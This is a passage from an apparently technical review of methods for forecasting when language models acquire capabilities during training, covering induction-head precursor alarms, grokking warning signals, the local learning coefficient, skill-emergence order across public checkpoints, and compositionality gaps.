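Another 15 models could not learn induction. Ten were trained on the same language without repetition, so copying would not have helped them. The other five had only one layer, and the circuit needs more than one. Howe needed these runs to count false alarms, because there can be none if every model acquires the capability.

Induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before induction in all 30 runs, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the time to emergence. Runs with earlier alarms almost always acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean exactly the same order). Aoyama and colleagues' formula would give the same emergence step for all 30 runs, because it uses only the training settings.

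A rule based on the training loss ordered the runs equally well (correlation 0.977). But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it fired after induction had emerged, even though Howe chose its threshold with hindsight. A rule can rank runs perfectly by detecting the change as it happens, so a high correlation is little evidence of forecasting ability without the lead time. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by correlation alone and reports this as a mistake in the design.

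Induction emerged at only modestly different steps across runs, so always guessing step 6,525, the middle of the range, would never have been more than 875 steps off. The alarm's forecasts were still better. Howe used half of the runs to set an interval around each forecast, typically 300 steps wide, and induction emerged within that interval in all 15 of the other runs.

None of the blocked runs set off the alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but its score never rose above 0.061 in those ten runs. Zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26%.

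### Three blind tests and a rule for timing

For the blind tests, Howe published the complete rule before training the new models and then scored it once.

| Blind test | What was new | Forecast interval | Runs inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| Second | Different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
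| Third | Different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

Howe changed the rule after the second test because other experiments had shown that the wait between the alarm and emergence was not fixed. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The ratio of the alarm step to the emergence step was steadier, with a median of 84.3% and a range of 74% to 90% across 80 runs. Since 1/0.843 is about 1.19, emergence should come at about 1.19 times the alarm step.

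Suppose the alarm sounds at step 5,000. The rule predicts emergence at step 5,950, with an interval from 5,550 to 6,800, so the wait could be between 550 and 1,800 steps. If the alarm sounds at step 20,000 in a slower run, the prediction is step 23,800 and the expected wait is four times as long. The new rule covers more kinds of run than the old one but is less precise. In the first example, its interval is 1,250 steps wide instead of 300.

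Part of this regularity is unsurprising, because a lower learning rate slows everything in training by about the same factor, which leaves the ratio between any two dates about the same. The third blind test changed only the learning rate, so it tested the new rule where it was most likely to hold. Five successes in five runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. It is more surprising that the ratio was similar in different languages. Howe can't explain why the ratio is about 0.84, but suggests that other patterns in the data compete with induction for the network's updates.

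### When the precursor is useful for its own sake

In the first artificial language, a previous-token head helps only with copying, so Howe built a second kind to challenge the rule. In this one, the next token depends on the current token and on one bit of information about the token before it, which means a previous-token head improves predictions even if nothing repeats.

Howe used this language to train ten models that could not learn induction, and the alarm sounded in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400. The alarm therefore could not distinguish models that could learn induction from models that could not. Howe had predicted this failure before running the test. The failure matters more than the successes because natural text resembles the second language. Previous-token heads have other uses in natural text, as do most of the simpler skills a dangerous capability would draw on.

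The fix was to raise an alarm only if, at the same evaluation, the previous-token score passed its threshold and the model's behaviour showed the kind of partial improvement that precedes the jump. The behavioural signal was also unreliable alone, misfiring briefly in 2 of 10 runs. In ten models that could learn induction, the order of the combined alarms exactly matched the order in which induction emerged, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The combined alarm produced no false alarms in the ten blocked models or in any of the study's 33 blocked runs overall, which puts the true false-alarm rate for runs of this kind below about 9%.

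This fix gives up part of the original idea. The previous-token head forms early in the second language whatever happens, so when the combined alarm went off probably depended mostly on the behavioural signal, which seems to measure the beginnings of the whole capability rather than one of its parts. To copy the method, developers would need a graded test of the dangerous capability itself, sensitive enough to detect partial success.

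A language may also fail to work as such a trap. Howe's first two attempts failed. One language was too hard to learn, so training did not push the head to form, and the other contained so much else to learn that induction did not appear before training ended.

### Public checkpoints

Howe looked for the same order of events in models that other organisations had trained. In five Pythia models, the previous-token score had risen roughly tenfold, to about 0.37, after 1.07 billion tokens, while the copy advantage was still close to zero. At the next checkpoint the copy advantage was 9.7 nats. An early OLMo model from the Allen Institute for AI had the head but not the capability at 8 billion tokens, and had both at 12 billion. OLMo-2 had only the head at 1 billion tokens and had both at 21 billion.

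The head came first in all seven models, which supports the claim about order outside artificial languages. The checkpoints are too far apart to show how much earlier it appeared. In OLMo-2, induction could have emerged anywhere between 1 and 21 billion tokens. One small Pythia model later lost much of its induction ability, and its score fell from 0.93 to 0.36, so a capability can disappear after a correct forecast.

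*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released additional training runs, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Howe overlooks these runs in arguing that public models cannot test forecasts for individual runs because each configuration has only one run. But Howe's conclusion still holds for induction, which appears between steps 512 and 1,000. Pythia has no checkpoint between those steps, so runs in which induction appears a few hundred steps apart look identical.

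The same runs show why a forecaster needs to choose the target carefully. van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy on standard tests developed very similarly across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in loss. But Baherwani and colleagues found that single capabilities emerged at different times in these runs. In a separate experiment, they trained small transformers to compute 16 output bits, each the parity of three input bits. Transformers trained from different seeds learned the 16 parities in different orders, although the parities were all equally hard. The order in one run is thus a poor guide to the order in the next unless some of the skills depend on others.

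### Grokking

In grokking, a network suddenly improves on new examples long after memorising its training examples. In a typical experiment, a small transformer is trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97. It soon answers every training question correctly but fails on sums it has not seen. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on those sums rises to nearly 100%. Training accuracy cannot be used to predict this rise, because it is already perfect.

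Howe developed the scoring method on 466 grokking runs, some on arithmetic and some on images of handwritten digits. A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new digit runs, or 60% of the delay between memorising and generalising. It raised no false alarms on runs that had settled into the wrong solution.

That forecaster failed when the training recipe changed. One of its inputs was the weight norm, the overall size of the network's weights, which normally falls as the network moves from memorising to generalising. Howe trained networks with the norm held at a level where ordinary networks never generalise, but these networks generalised anyway. An alarm based on the norm alone gave a median warning of zero steps. The combined forecaster also failed, because it used the norm and similar signals to rule out false alarms, and the intervention had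 changed those signals. A simpler probe of the network's internal representations still gave thousands of steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms when blocked runs looked like successful ones.

If a developer tunes a monitor to avoid false alarms on past models, it can miss the capability when the training recipe changes. Howe partly solved this problem by combining the simpler probe with a range of weight norms. Howe took this range from earlier experiments that had linked it to generalising, instead of fitting it to the new data. This approach required knowing why the norm mattered, but it gave 12,400 steps of warning and no misses under the changed recipe.

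Other researchers have found signals that precede grokking, but their tests leave out much of what a forecast needs. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measured the distance between a network's internal representations of different answers, relative to the spread among its representations of the same answer. In eight runs on modular multiplication, this ratio crossed its threshold an average of 950 steps before grokking, while the weight norm crossed its own about 450 steps after. On a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the norm led by 12,600 steps. A signal that gives ample warning on one task can be useless on another. All eight multiplication runs grokked, so they can't show how often the ratio would raise a false alarm.

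Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the order of training updates affects a network's weights. The method updates the network on two batches of data in one order, then in the reverse order from the same starting weights, and compares the results. The difference grows when the loss surface is strongly curved. On a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, an alarm based on this difference was triggered before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, and was not triggered in the twelfth. Another signal, based on how concentrated the weights' movement was in one direction, changed before grokking on a bracket-counting task but after it on the command task.

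The alarm often came well before grokking, with a lead time of up to 97% of the time to grokking, but it was little help in predicting when grokking would happen. Two runs of the command task with the same learning rate both triggered the alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu fitted a close relationship between lead time and grokking time, but this is almost automatic when the alarm always comes early, because the lead time is then nearly the whole grokking time. A forecaster also doesn't know the grokking time in advance. In earlier arithmetic experiments, the curvature measure rose 30- to 50-fold even in runs that never grokked. The alarm requires both a tenfold rise and a minimum absolute value, so only the minimum could have prevented false alarms in those runs.

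*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) reported both lead times and false alarms two months before Howe wrote that earlier work had never scored such signals as forecasts. Wang, Ying and Kanamori tracked the probabilities that a network assigned to the correct answers on 100 training examples, and fitted a simple model to their recent movement. They raised an alarm when the model's error stayed above ten times its normal level. The alarm preceded grokking in 4 of the 5 runs that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but also sounded in 6 of the 12 that did not. At those rates, an alarm would raise a 10% probability of grokking to only 15%. A more sensitive threshold caught all five but set off the alarm in 11 of the 12 others. On another set of seeds, the original rule rarely raised an alarm and missed every run that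 grokked.

It is unclear how often anything like grokking happens in large models, which see most of their training text only once or a few times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* examined a 7-billion-parameter model in 2025 that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model memorised training examples well before it could generalise from them, and in between, the routes that different examples took through the network became more similar. Measuring these routes tracks generalisation without a separate test set, but predicting when generalisation will emerge is harder.

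### The local learning coefficient

All the forecasts of induction relied on a known circuit. To forecast a capability that nobody has reverse-engineered, developers would need a signal that reveals a coming change even when they don't know the capability's parts. The best-developed candidate is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the network's weights.

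Take a point in training where the loss is at a local minimum, and consider all nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so does the volume $V(\varepsilon)$ of those settings. Ignoring a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. With a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the allowed range is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda=1/2$. With a loss of $w^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda=1/4$. Making $\varepsilon$ ten thousand times smaller shrinks the first range a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. A lower coefficient means that the weights can vary more without harming performance, so the solution is simpler in this sense. To estimate it in a real network, researchers let the weights wander randomly near their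 current values and measure how much the loss rises.

The theory behind the measure explains how steady learning can produce a sudden change. For a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

$$n\,\ell+\lambda\ln n,$$

where $\ell$ is its average loss. Compare a simple solution with a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10 to a complex one with a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 30. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 20,000 examples and then switches to the complex one.

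*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the coefficient during the training of a language model with 3 million parameters. The researchers divided training into five stages at the points where the coefficient's curve flattened. In the first stage, the model learned which pairs of tokens are common, and in the second it learned longer common phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth. The researchers found no notable change in behaviour or structure during the fifth.

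This analysis was retrospective. A plateau in a curve is hard to recognise until the curve starts changing again, and the researchers used other measurements to identify what each stage contained. They also found that the heads that later formed the induction circuit began exchanging information in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. This exchange might give an earlier warning than the previous-token score, but the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had seen the finished circuit.

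The coefficient doesn't always rise as a model improves. It fell during the third stage. In a second model, trained on regression problems, it fell while the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs, so a forecaster can't treat a rise as the sign of a new capability. Hoogland and colleagues also expect the method to detect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning. A narrow but dangerous skill might not visibly change the curve.

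Timing is also hard to predict because gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) derived the coefficient for simple networks that can grok. The general solution has a lower coefficient than the memorised one, which explains why the theory favours it, but they attribute the timing of the transition to training dynamics. The coefficient could therefore help predict which solution a network will reach, but not when.

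Spectral warnings are more explicitly about the future. Howe reports that Hennick and Corlouer (2026) found warnings of four kinds of transition in training, using a quantity modelled on heat capacity in physics and calculated from the spectrum of a matrix. They reported no lead times or false-alarm rates. Howe's own results with a different spectral signal suggest caution. That signal gave 34,200 steps of warning before grokking in a first round of tests, but raised false alarms on new blocked runs in a second. It had mostly been detecting Howe's interventions in training, not the approach of grokking.

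### Features and breakthroughs found afterwards

Other methods try to find the parts themselves. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that responds to a recognisable pattern, such as a plural noun. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, traced features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They trained a crosscoder, a tool that finds one shared list of features for all the checkpoints and estimates each feature's strength at each checkpoint.

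Most features began to form around step 1,000. In the larger model (6.9 billion parameters), features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was weak (0.31).

These dates are surprisingly late given Howe's finding that smaller Pythia models could already do induction by step 1,000. But Howe tested whether models could copy random sequences, while Ge and colleagues looked in one layer for features that respond to particular kinds of repetition. A forecast has to specify how it measures when a capability arrives, because the same model could seem to acquire it a hundred times later by one measure than by another.

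Ge and colleagues also linked features to a model's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. To complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that recognise phrases such as "near the desk". Removing a few dozen features destroyed the ability. But the features that mattered most changed during training, so a monitor that tracked only the early ones would have missed how the model later did the task. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia checkpoints in a similar way and found that more abstract grammatical features replaced features for specific words even after accuracy had stopped improving.

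A crosscoder needs the later checkpoints to define its features, so, like the method of Minniti and colleagues, it works only after the fact.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden improvements that a smooth loss curve hides. If a model learns many skills abruptly but at different times, the average loss can still fall smoothly. They broke down each change in the loss by training example and by the direction in which the weights had moved, then grouped examples that improved at the same time along the same direction.

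On three-digit addition, this method separated out sums that require carrying a digit. In its purest group, 97% of the examples involved carrying, compared with at most 51% when examples were grouped by their ordinary loss curves. About a third of the groups improved suddenly after the overall loss had levelled off, whereas the ordinary curves showed no such improvements. In a model trained on English Wikipedia, the groups often matched grammatical patterns, such as words that follow a comma.

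This method also requires a finished run, because it keeps only the directions along which the loss fell over the whole run. People then have to work out what each group has in common. The models had 9 million and 40 million parameters, and in the addition experiment the researchers measured the loss every 20 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that measuring this often may not be possible with larger models. Neither this study nor the crosscoder work on features tested whether the same parts precede the same capability in a new run.

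### What a larger test would require

Howe's scored forecasts of language-model capabilities cover only induction and come from two-layer models and artificial languages, with checks on public models of up to about a billion parameters. The experiments included 118 language-model runs and needed only a single consumer graphics card. Howe says they do not establish that the method works on leading models. Most capabilities of concern have no known precursor circuit, and a laboratory trains its largest model once, with no blocked runs for comparison.

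Howe proposes that laboratories build a library of blocked runs by removing the training signal that a capability needs. The team that filtered biological-hazard knowledge out of its training text did something close to this at moderate scale. The most useful blocked runs would keep the precursors, since the failure Howe found in the second language can be seen only in those runs. For network attacks, that might mean keeping ordinary text about programming and system administration while removing descriptions of intrusions. It would be hard to show that a model trained this way could not work out an attack from the remaining text.

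Laboratories could instead measure the ratio between alarm and emergence in small models and apply it to a large one. Nobody knows whether the ratio stays the same as models grow. In the grokking experiments, thresholds that Howe fitted on arithmetic did not work on digit images, and vice versa. Chance can also distort comparisons between sizes. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, the same ability appeared to improve smoothly or to jump with model size, depending on the random seed. A laboratory with one run at each size could not tell whether an unexpected jump came from the larger model or from the seed.

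## The order in which language models acquire skills in pretraining

Howe could forecast induction from inside a training run only because other researchers had already analyzed the circuit behind it. Testing a model's skills with questions doesn't require understanding its circuits, and anyone can do it on the public checkpoints of large models. If different models learn skills in the same order, developers could use that order to predict which skills a model will learn next, even when nobody understands the circuits behind them.

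Liu and colleagues call their version of this idea the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. It predicts that a model learns a composite task no earlier than its parts, that different models learn tasks in a similar order, and that tasks with similar representations inside a model have similar learning curves.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

The test set has 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, naming a country's capital or working out whom a pronoun refers to. The other 38 tasks are chains of simple ones. In one, the model has to translate "hola" into English and reverse it, giving "olleh". In a longer chain, it has to make "child" plural, capitalize every letter and reverse the result, giving "NERDLIHC". Only an exact match counts as correct.

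Liu and colleagues ran these tasks on open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 checkpoints per model, from within the first trillion tokens of training. They reported a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, although 20 checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. They usually set the emergence threshold at a fixed 80% accuracy.

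Copying and simple questions about pronouns came first in all the models Liu and colleagues tested. Changing letters to capitals or lower case came next, followed by plurals and gerunds, then translation, and finally many harder and composite tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs, ranging from 0.64, between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model, to 0.93. (The paper lists nine models, but 45 pairs require ten, and the results include an extra Pythia model.) Two models of the same size, one trained mainly on natural language and the other on data with much more code, had a correlation of 0.87.

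Part of this agreement may come from tasks that neither model learned. Liu and colleagues ranked all the tasks a model never learned as tied for last, so two models that fail at the same tasks automatically agree about them. If two models both failed to learn the same 40 of 100 tasks and learned the other 60 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be 0.77. The real number of shared failures is probably smaller, but 12 of the 38 composites end with spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training. Liu and colleagues do not report the correlation for just the tasks that both models learned.

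### How the threshold creates an order

The agreement also depends on how they define emergence. They compared 36 pairs of models under four definitions:

| A task has emerged when accuracy reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80%, at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
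| 80% of the model's own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues prefer the fixed thresholds because a weak model can reach half its own best score and still be unable to do the task. They suggest that a fixed threshold marks when the necessary computation starts to work.

But a fixed threshold can also rank one task before another when the model learns both over the same period. Suppose accuracy on each task rises quickly at first and then levels off, as $A(1-e^{-t/100})$, where $t$ is billions of tokens and $A$ is the final accuracy. A task with a final accuracy of 95% passes the 50% mark after 75 billion tokens, while one with a final accuracy of 55% passes it after 240 billion. Both reach half of their own final accuracy after 69 billion. Here, the fixed threshold ranks the tasks by their final accuracy. If the same tasks are hard for different models, this ranking will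 be similar across those models, even if they don't begin to learn the tasks in the same order.

A developer can still use such an order to predict what a new model will learn next. If the model has just learned plurals, for example, the developer could expect translation to follow. However, the same task emerged at quite different times in different models, so the order alone can't be used to predict when a skill will emerge. It also leaves out any capability that none of the earlier models acquired.

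### Whether the whole needs the parts

Liu and colleagues found that a composite emerged before at least one of its parts in 22 of 76 comparisons. They call 19 of these weak inversions, because the composite came before only one part, and 3 strong inversions, because it came before both. They do not define the 76 comparisons in the main text or the appendix. They had planned to count violations over every combination of composite, part and model, which would give at least 684 cases for nine models and two parts per composite. The number 76 is twice the number of composites, but that isn't enough to establish what they counted.

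If each comparison were a forecast, an alarm triggered only after both parts had emerged would have come too late in 22 cases (29%). The other 54 cases include ties, in which the composite and a part emerged at the same checkpoint, leaving no warning time. An alarm triggered by the first part would have come too late in only 3 cases (4%), but it would also have gone off for more models that never learned the composite.

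As with the ten-step tasks earlier, the scoring alone can make the parts pass a shared threshold before the whole task does, so these 54 cases are weak evidence that models need the parts to learn the whole task.

The faster accuracy rises, the shorter the gap between the emergence of the parts and that of the composite. Suppose a composite has two parts, accuracy on both rises at the same rate, and errors are independent. When each part reaches 80%, the composite is at 64%, and it reaches 80% only when each part is at 89%. If accuracy on the parts rises by one percentage point every 10 billion tokens, the composite emerges about 94 billion tokens after them. If it rises ten times as fast, the gap is about 9 billion tokens. With checkpoints 20 to 50 billion tokens apart, the parts and the composite would then usually emerge at the same checkpoint, and Liu and colleagues count such ties in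 favour of their hypothesis.

The wide spacing between Liu and colleagues' checkpoints matters most early in training. Van der Wal and colleagues note that earlier work found several kinds of circuit, including induction heads, forming in Pythia models between about 2 and 10 billion tokens. That whole period falls between two of Liu and colleagues' checkpoints, so their data cannot show whether previous-token heads or induction appeared first in public models.

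The 22 inversions are more informative, because the arithmetic does not produce them. Noise in the scores could explain some. In others, the model may have solved the composite task without doing one of the steps. For example, one task is to reverse a word such as "Afghanistan" and give the last letter, but a model can get "A" by taking the first letter of the original word. Similarly, giving the first letter of the plural of "child" doesn't require forming the plural.

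All three strong inversions involve the simple first-letter task. Liu and colleagues' example input for that task is a phrase, "the cat went up the tree", whereas the composites use single words. A model might find the first letter of a word but handle a phrase incorrectly. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) ran the same collection of tasks on smaller models and kept the 17 on which at least one model reached 80%. Those 17 include the first letter of a plural and the last letter of a reversed word, but neither the simple first-letter task nor reversal alone. A monitor that used those two simple tasks as precursor signals would have missed both composites.

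Some of the inversions may therefore reflect flawed test design rather than a direct route to the composite, like the one small networks sometimes take. Either would make a forecast wrong. To test for dependence, researchers would have to remove the data that teach a part, as Michaud and colleagues did with parities. An easier check would be to compare accuracy on the composite with the product of the parts' accuracies at the same checkpoint. If the composite's accuracy were far below that product, it would suggest that the list of parts is incomplete.

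### A reconstruction of learning curves

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on 26 composite tasks changed during training. They gave a model prompts for each task, recorded its internal state at the last token before the answer, and averaged these states over the prompts it answered correctly. They used this average, a list of numbers, as the model's representation of the task. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they used the output of selected attention heads instead.

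They then left out one composite $c$ at a time and predicted its accuracy at training step $t$ from the other tasks' accuracies $a_j$ at the same step:

$$\hat a_c(t)=\sum_j w_{cj}\,a_j(t).$$

The weights $w_{cj}$ depend only on how similar the tasks' representations are, so they stay the same for the whole curve. If the model represents "translate French into English, in capitals" much as it represents a few other translation tasks, its predicted curve is mostly a blend of those tasks' curves.

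Depending on the model, the squared correlation ($R^2$) between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, and the average error was 7 to 20 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues predicted from simple tasks alone, the error grew in all nine models, by 13.5 points on average. They conclude that the curves of composite tasks share something that the curves of simple tasks lack.

The $R^2$ values largely hide this problem because they measure whether two curves rise and fall together and ignore differences in level. A prediction of half the true accuracy at every step would get a perfect score. When the predictions for the 13-billion-parameter model used only simple tasks, $R^2$ rose from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error also rose, from 10 to 24 points. An error that large could move the predicted emergence point by many checkpoints or remove it.

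Even the more accurate version reconstructs past accuracy rather than forecasting it. To predict accuracy at step $t$, it needs the other tasks' accuracies at step $t$, so it can't predict accuracy at future steps. It also needs a representation of the composite task, which comes only from correctly answered prompts. The model must therefore already be able to do at least some of the task at the checkpoint where the researchers record its internal states. Liu and colleagues do not state which checkpoint that was. If it was the last one, they reconstructed the history of a skill the model had already acquired.

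The method could still save work by estimating learning curves without testing every task at every checkpoint. But it can't represent a dangerous capability for which a model has never produced a correct answer. The most accurate predictions also relied on other composites, some very similar to the one being predicted. Before the first dangerous composite appears, a developer may have no similar composites to base a prediction on.

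### A theory in which combinations keep pace with single skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, propose a different relationship between individual skills and combinations of them. In their theory, understanding a short text requires several skills, drawn at random from a large set, and multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood the text. The model's competence on a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that require that skill, and its competence on a pair of skills is defined the same way, using texts that require both.

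Under these definitions, competence on a single skill gives little early warning of competence on combinations of skills. Every text requires several skills, so if all skills and texts are equally common, competence on one skill is the average of competence on all the pairs that include it. A model with 90% competence on a skill must therefore average 90% on that skill's pairs, and can score below 50% on at most a fifth of them. Liu and colleagues test simple skills alone, which is why a simple skill can appear well before the skills built from it in their data.

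Arora and Goyal's main result describes what happens as language models grow. Some of a model's loss is unavoidable, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest roughly halves each time the model and its training data both grow tenfold. If each text requires eight skills and a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, the theorem guarantees competence of at least about 69% on at least 80% of skills, however those mistakes are distributed.

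After a tenfold increase in scale, the model makes mistakes on only 5% of texts. If we join the texts in random pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain a mistake, so the same calculation gives the same guarantee for pairs of skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about $10^{32}$ ways to fill eight places, far more than any training data could cover, so the model must succeed on combinations it has never seen.

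This argument uses a weak sense of "combining" skills. When two unrelated texts are joined, a pair can include one skill from each, and a model is competent on that pair if it gets both texts right. An attacker who has to use the result of one step in the next needs more than that. On the chained mathematics problems, for example, a model solved far fewer chains than expected from its accuracy on single problems. Arora and Goyal's theory doesn't rule out such a shortfall, because its guarantees cover only texts like those in the training data.

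The theorem also guarantees nothing for up to a fifth of the pairs in the example, and a dangerous combination could be one of them. Arora and Goyal say they can't predict how quickly the loss falls within a specialised field such as science. Because the theorem gives a minimum level of competence, models may acquire combinations sooner than it guarantees, so a forecaster can't use it to set a minimum lead time.

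### Skills that speed up other skills

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) directly tests what happens when a developer changes the supply of a component skill. Neither the order of emergence nor Arora and Goyal's theory shows this. The paper draws an arrow from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an equal mixture of the two learns B with no more total data than it would need if trained on B alone. Since half of the mixture is about A, an arrow means that examples of A help the model learn B at least as much as the examples of B they replace.

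One of their tasks gives a series of statements, such as $r=1$, $y=\text{not } r$ and $b=\text{not } y$, and asks for the value of one letter. A 125-million-parameter model learned to answer questions about the third statement in the series in 36% fewer steps when a third of the data was about the first statement and a third about the second. This suggests a dependence between the skills, but speedups can also occur without one. In three-digit addition, a model learned the last digit of the answer in 32% fewer steps when half of the data was about the tens digit, although working out the last digit doesn't require the tens digit.

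The models in both examples also learned the target skill without the helper, so an arrow from A to B means that A helps a model learn B, not that B requires A. A developer who adds data for A should expect B sooner, but can't rule out B just because A is absent.

The arrows also depend on how researchers divide the data into skills. Chen and colleagues found 97.4% of the possible arrows when they divided a set of instructions by type, 42.7% when they divided language tasks by category, and 3.9% when they divided legal texts by source. If nearly every skill helps every other, or almost none do, a forecaster can't use the graph to choose which components to watch.

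Chen and colleagues also tried to recover the skills in the letter task without labels. Grouping examples by how their losses changed across ten training runs was 61% accurate, compared with at most 39% for grouping them by the similarity of their representations. However, the researchers had designed these skills themselves, and the loss-based method needs several training runs in which models have already learned the skills.

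The graph is meant to speed up training. Chen and colleagues used it to choose data for further training of a 3-billion-parameter model, which scored higher after 1 billion of these tokens than after 3 billion drawn equally from each source. A developer who chooses data this way could shorten the time between a model learning a component skill and learning the composite, which would make lead times estimated from earlier models too long.

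### Other architectures, seeds and starting points

The most extensive evidence for a shared order concerns next-word prediction, which is simpler than the tasks models are usually tested on. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of over 1,400 checkpoints with predictions made by counting words. Early in training, a model's predictions most resembled plain word frequencies. They then came to resemble counts of two-word sequences, then three-word sequences, and so on, while moving away from the simpler counts. Transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters showed this pattern, as did models with two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV.

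When Michaelov and colleagues trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards. These runs covered only about 2 billion tokens each, so they ended before the second checkpoint in most of Liu and colleagues' runs. Still, such close agreement across architectures suggests that the data largely determine this early order.

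As with the unrelated parities, frequency alone could produce that order, because short word sequences recur more often than long ones. If frequency also determines when models learn larger skills, developers who train on similar web text will see similar orders, but a developer who adds a lot of specialised data may see a different one.

Models with similar average scores can also differ in what they have learned. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the individual answers of Pythia models trained from different seeds, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Two models can therefore pass the same threshold at the same time but answer partly different questions correctly. If a composite skill needs a component skill only in certain situations, the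 average score may not show which model has the component skill in those situations.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether models learn skills in the same order when training starts differently. They trained four versions of a 254-million-parameter transformer on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One version started from random weights. The other three first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial data, consisting of logical proofs, nested brackets or simple algorithms such as sorting.

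The version that started with proofs reached an average of 80% on the 17 tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the ordinary version. It finished at 87.4% and the ordinary version at 77.3%, so the ordinary version must have fallen back after reaching 80%. The two differed by only 1% in perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, so a developer who used perplexity to judge when the skills would appear would have missed most of this change in timing.

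The order changed less than the timing. The order in the ordinary version had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the order in each of the others. The lowest correlation was 0.56, between the versions that started with proofs and with brackets, and the highest was 0.90, between those that started with proofs and with algorithms. Each correlation is based on only 10 to 15 tasks. Two of the 17 tasks had only six true-or-false questions each, so a model that guessed would have about an 11% chance of scoring above 80% at a given checkpoint. Cheng and colleagues also trained each version in full only once. Without a second ordinary run from another seed, we can't tell how much of the difference in order came from the artificial data and how much from chance.

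## Joining known skills after pretraining

Language models are first trained to predict text, which is called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune them on a smaller set of chosen examples. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is trained to make the kinds of attempt that earned a reward more often. A model can begin these later stages with every skill that a composite capability requires, and only need to learn to combine them. Its scores on the individual skills would then be near 100% whether the capability was a week or five years away.

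### Two-step questions

Answering "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires two facts, who directed the film and when that person was born. Press and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-3 models could often give both facts separately but still got the combined question wrong. They called this failure the compositionality gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, counting only questions for which it can do both steps. A model that can do both steps for 60 questions but answers only 45 of the combined questions correctly has a gap of 25%.

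On 18 two-step tasks, the gap of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ranged from 20% to 100%. Across tasks, how often the model could do both steps had no correlation with how often it could also do the combination. On a subset of four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for one with 405 billion, but it did not fall between 70 billion and 405 billion. Writing out reasoning first also helped. OpenAI's o4-mini, which does this, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which does not.

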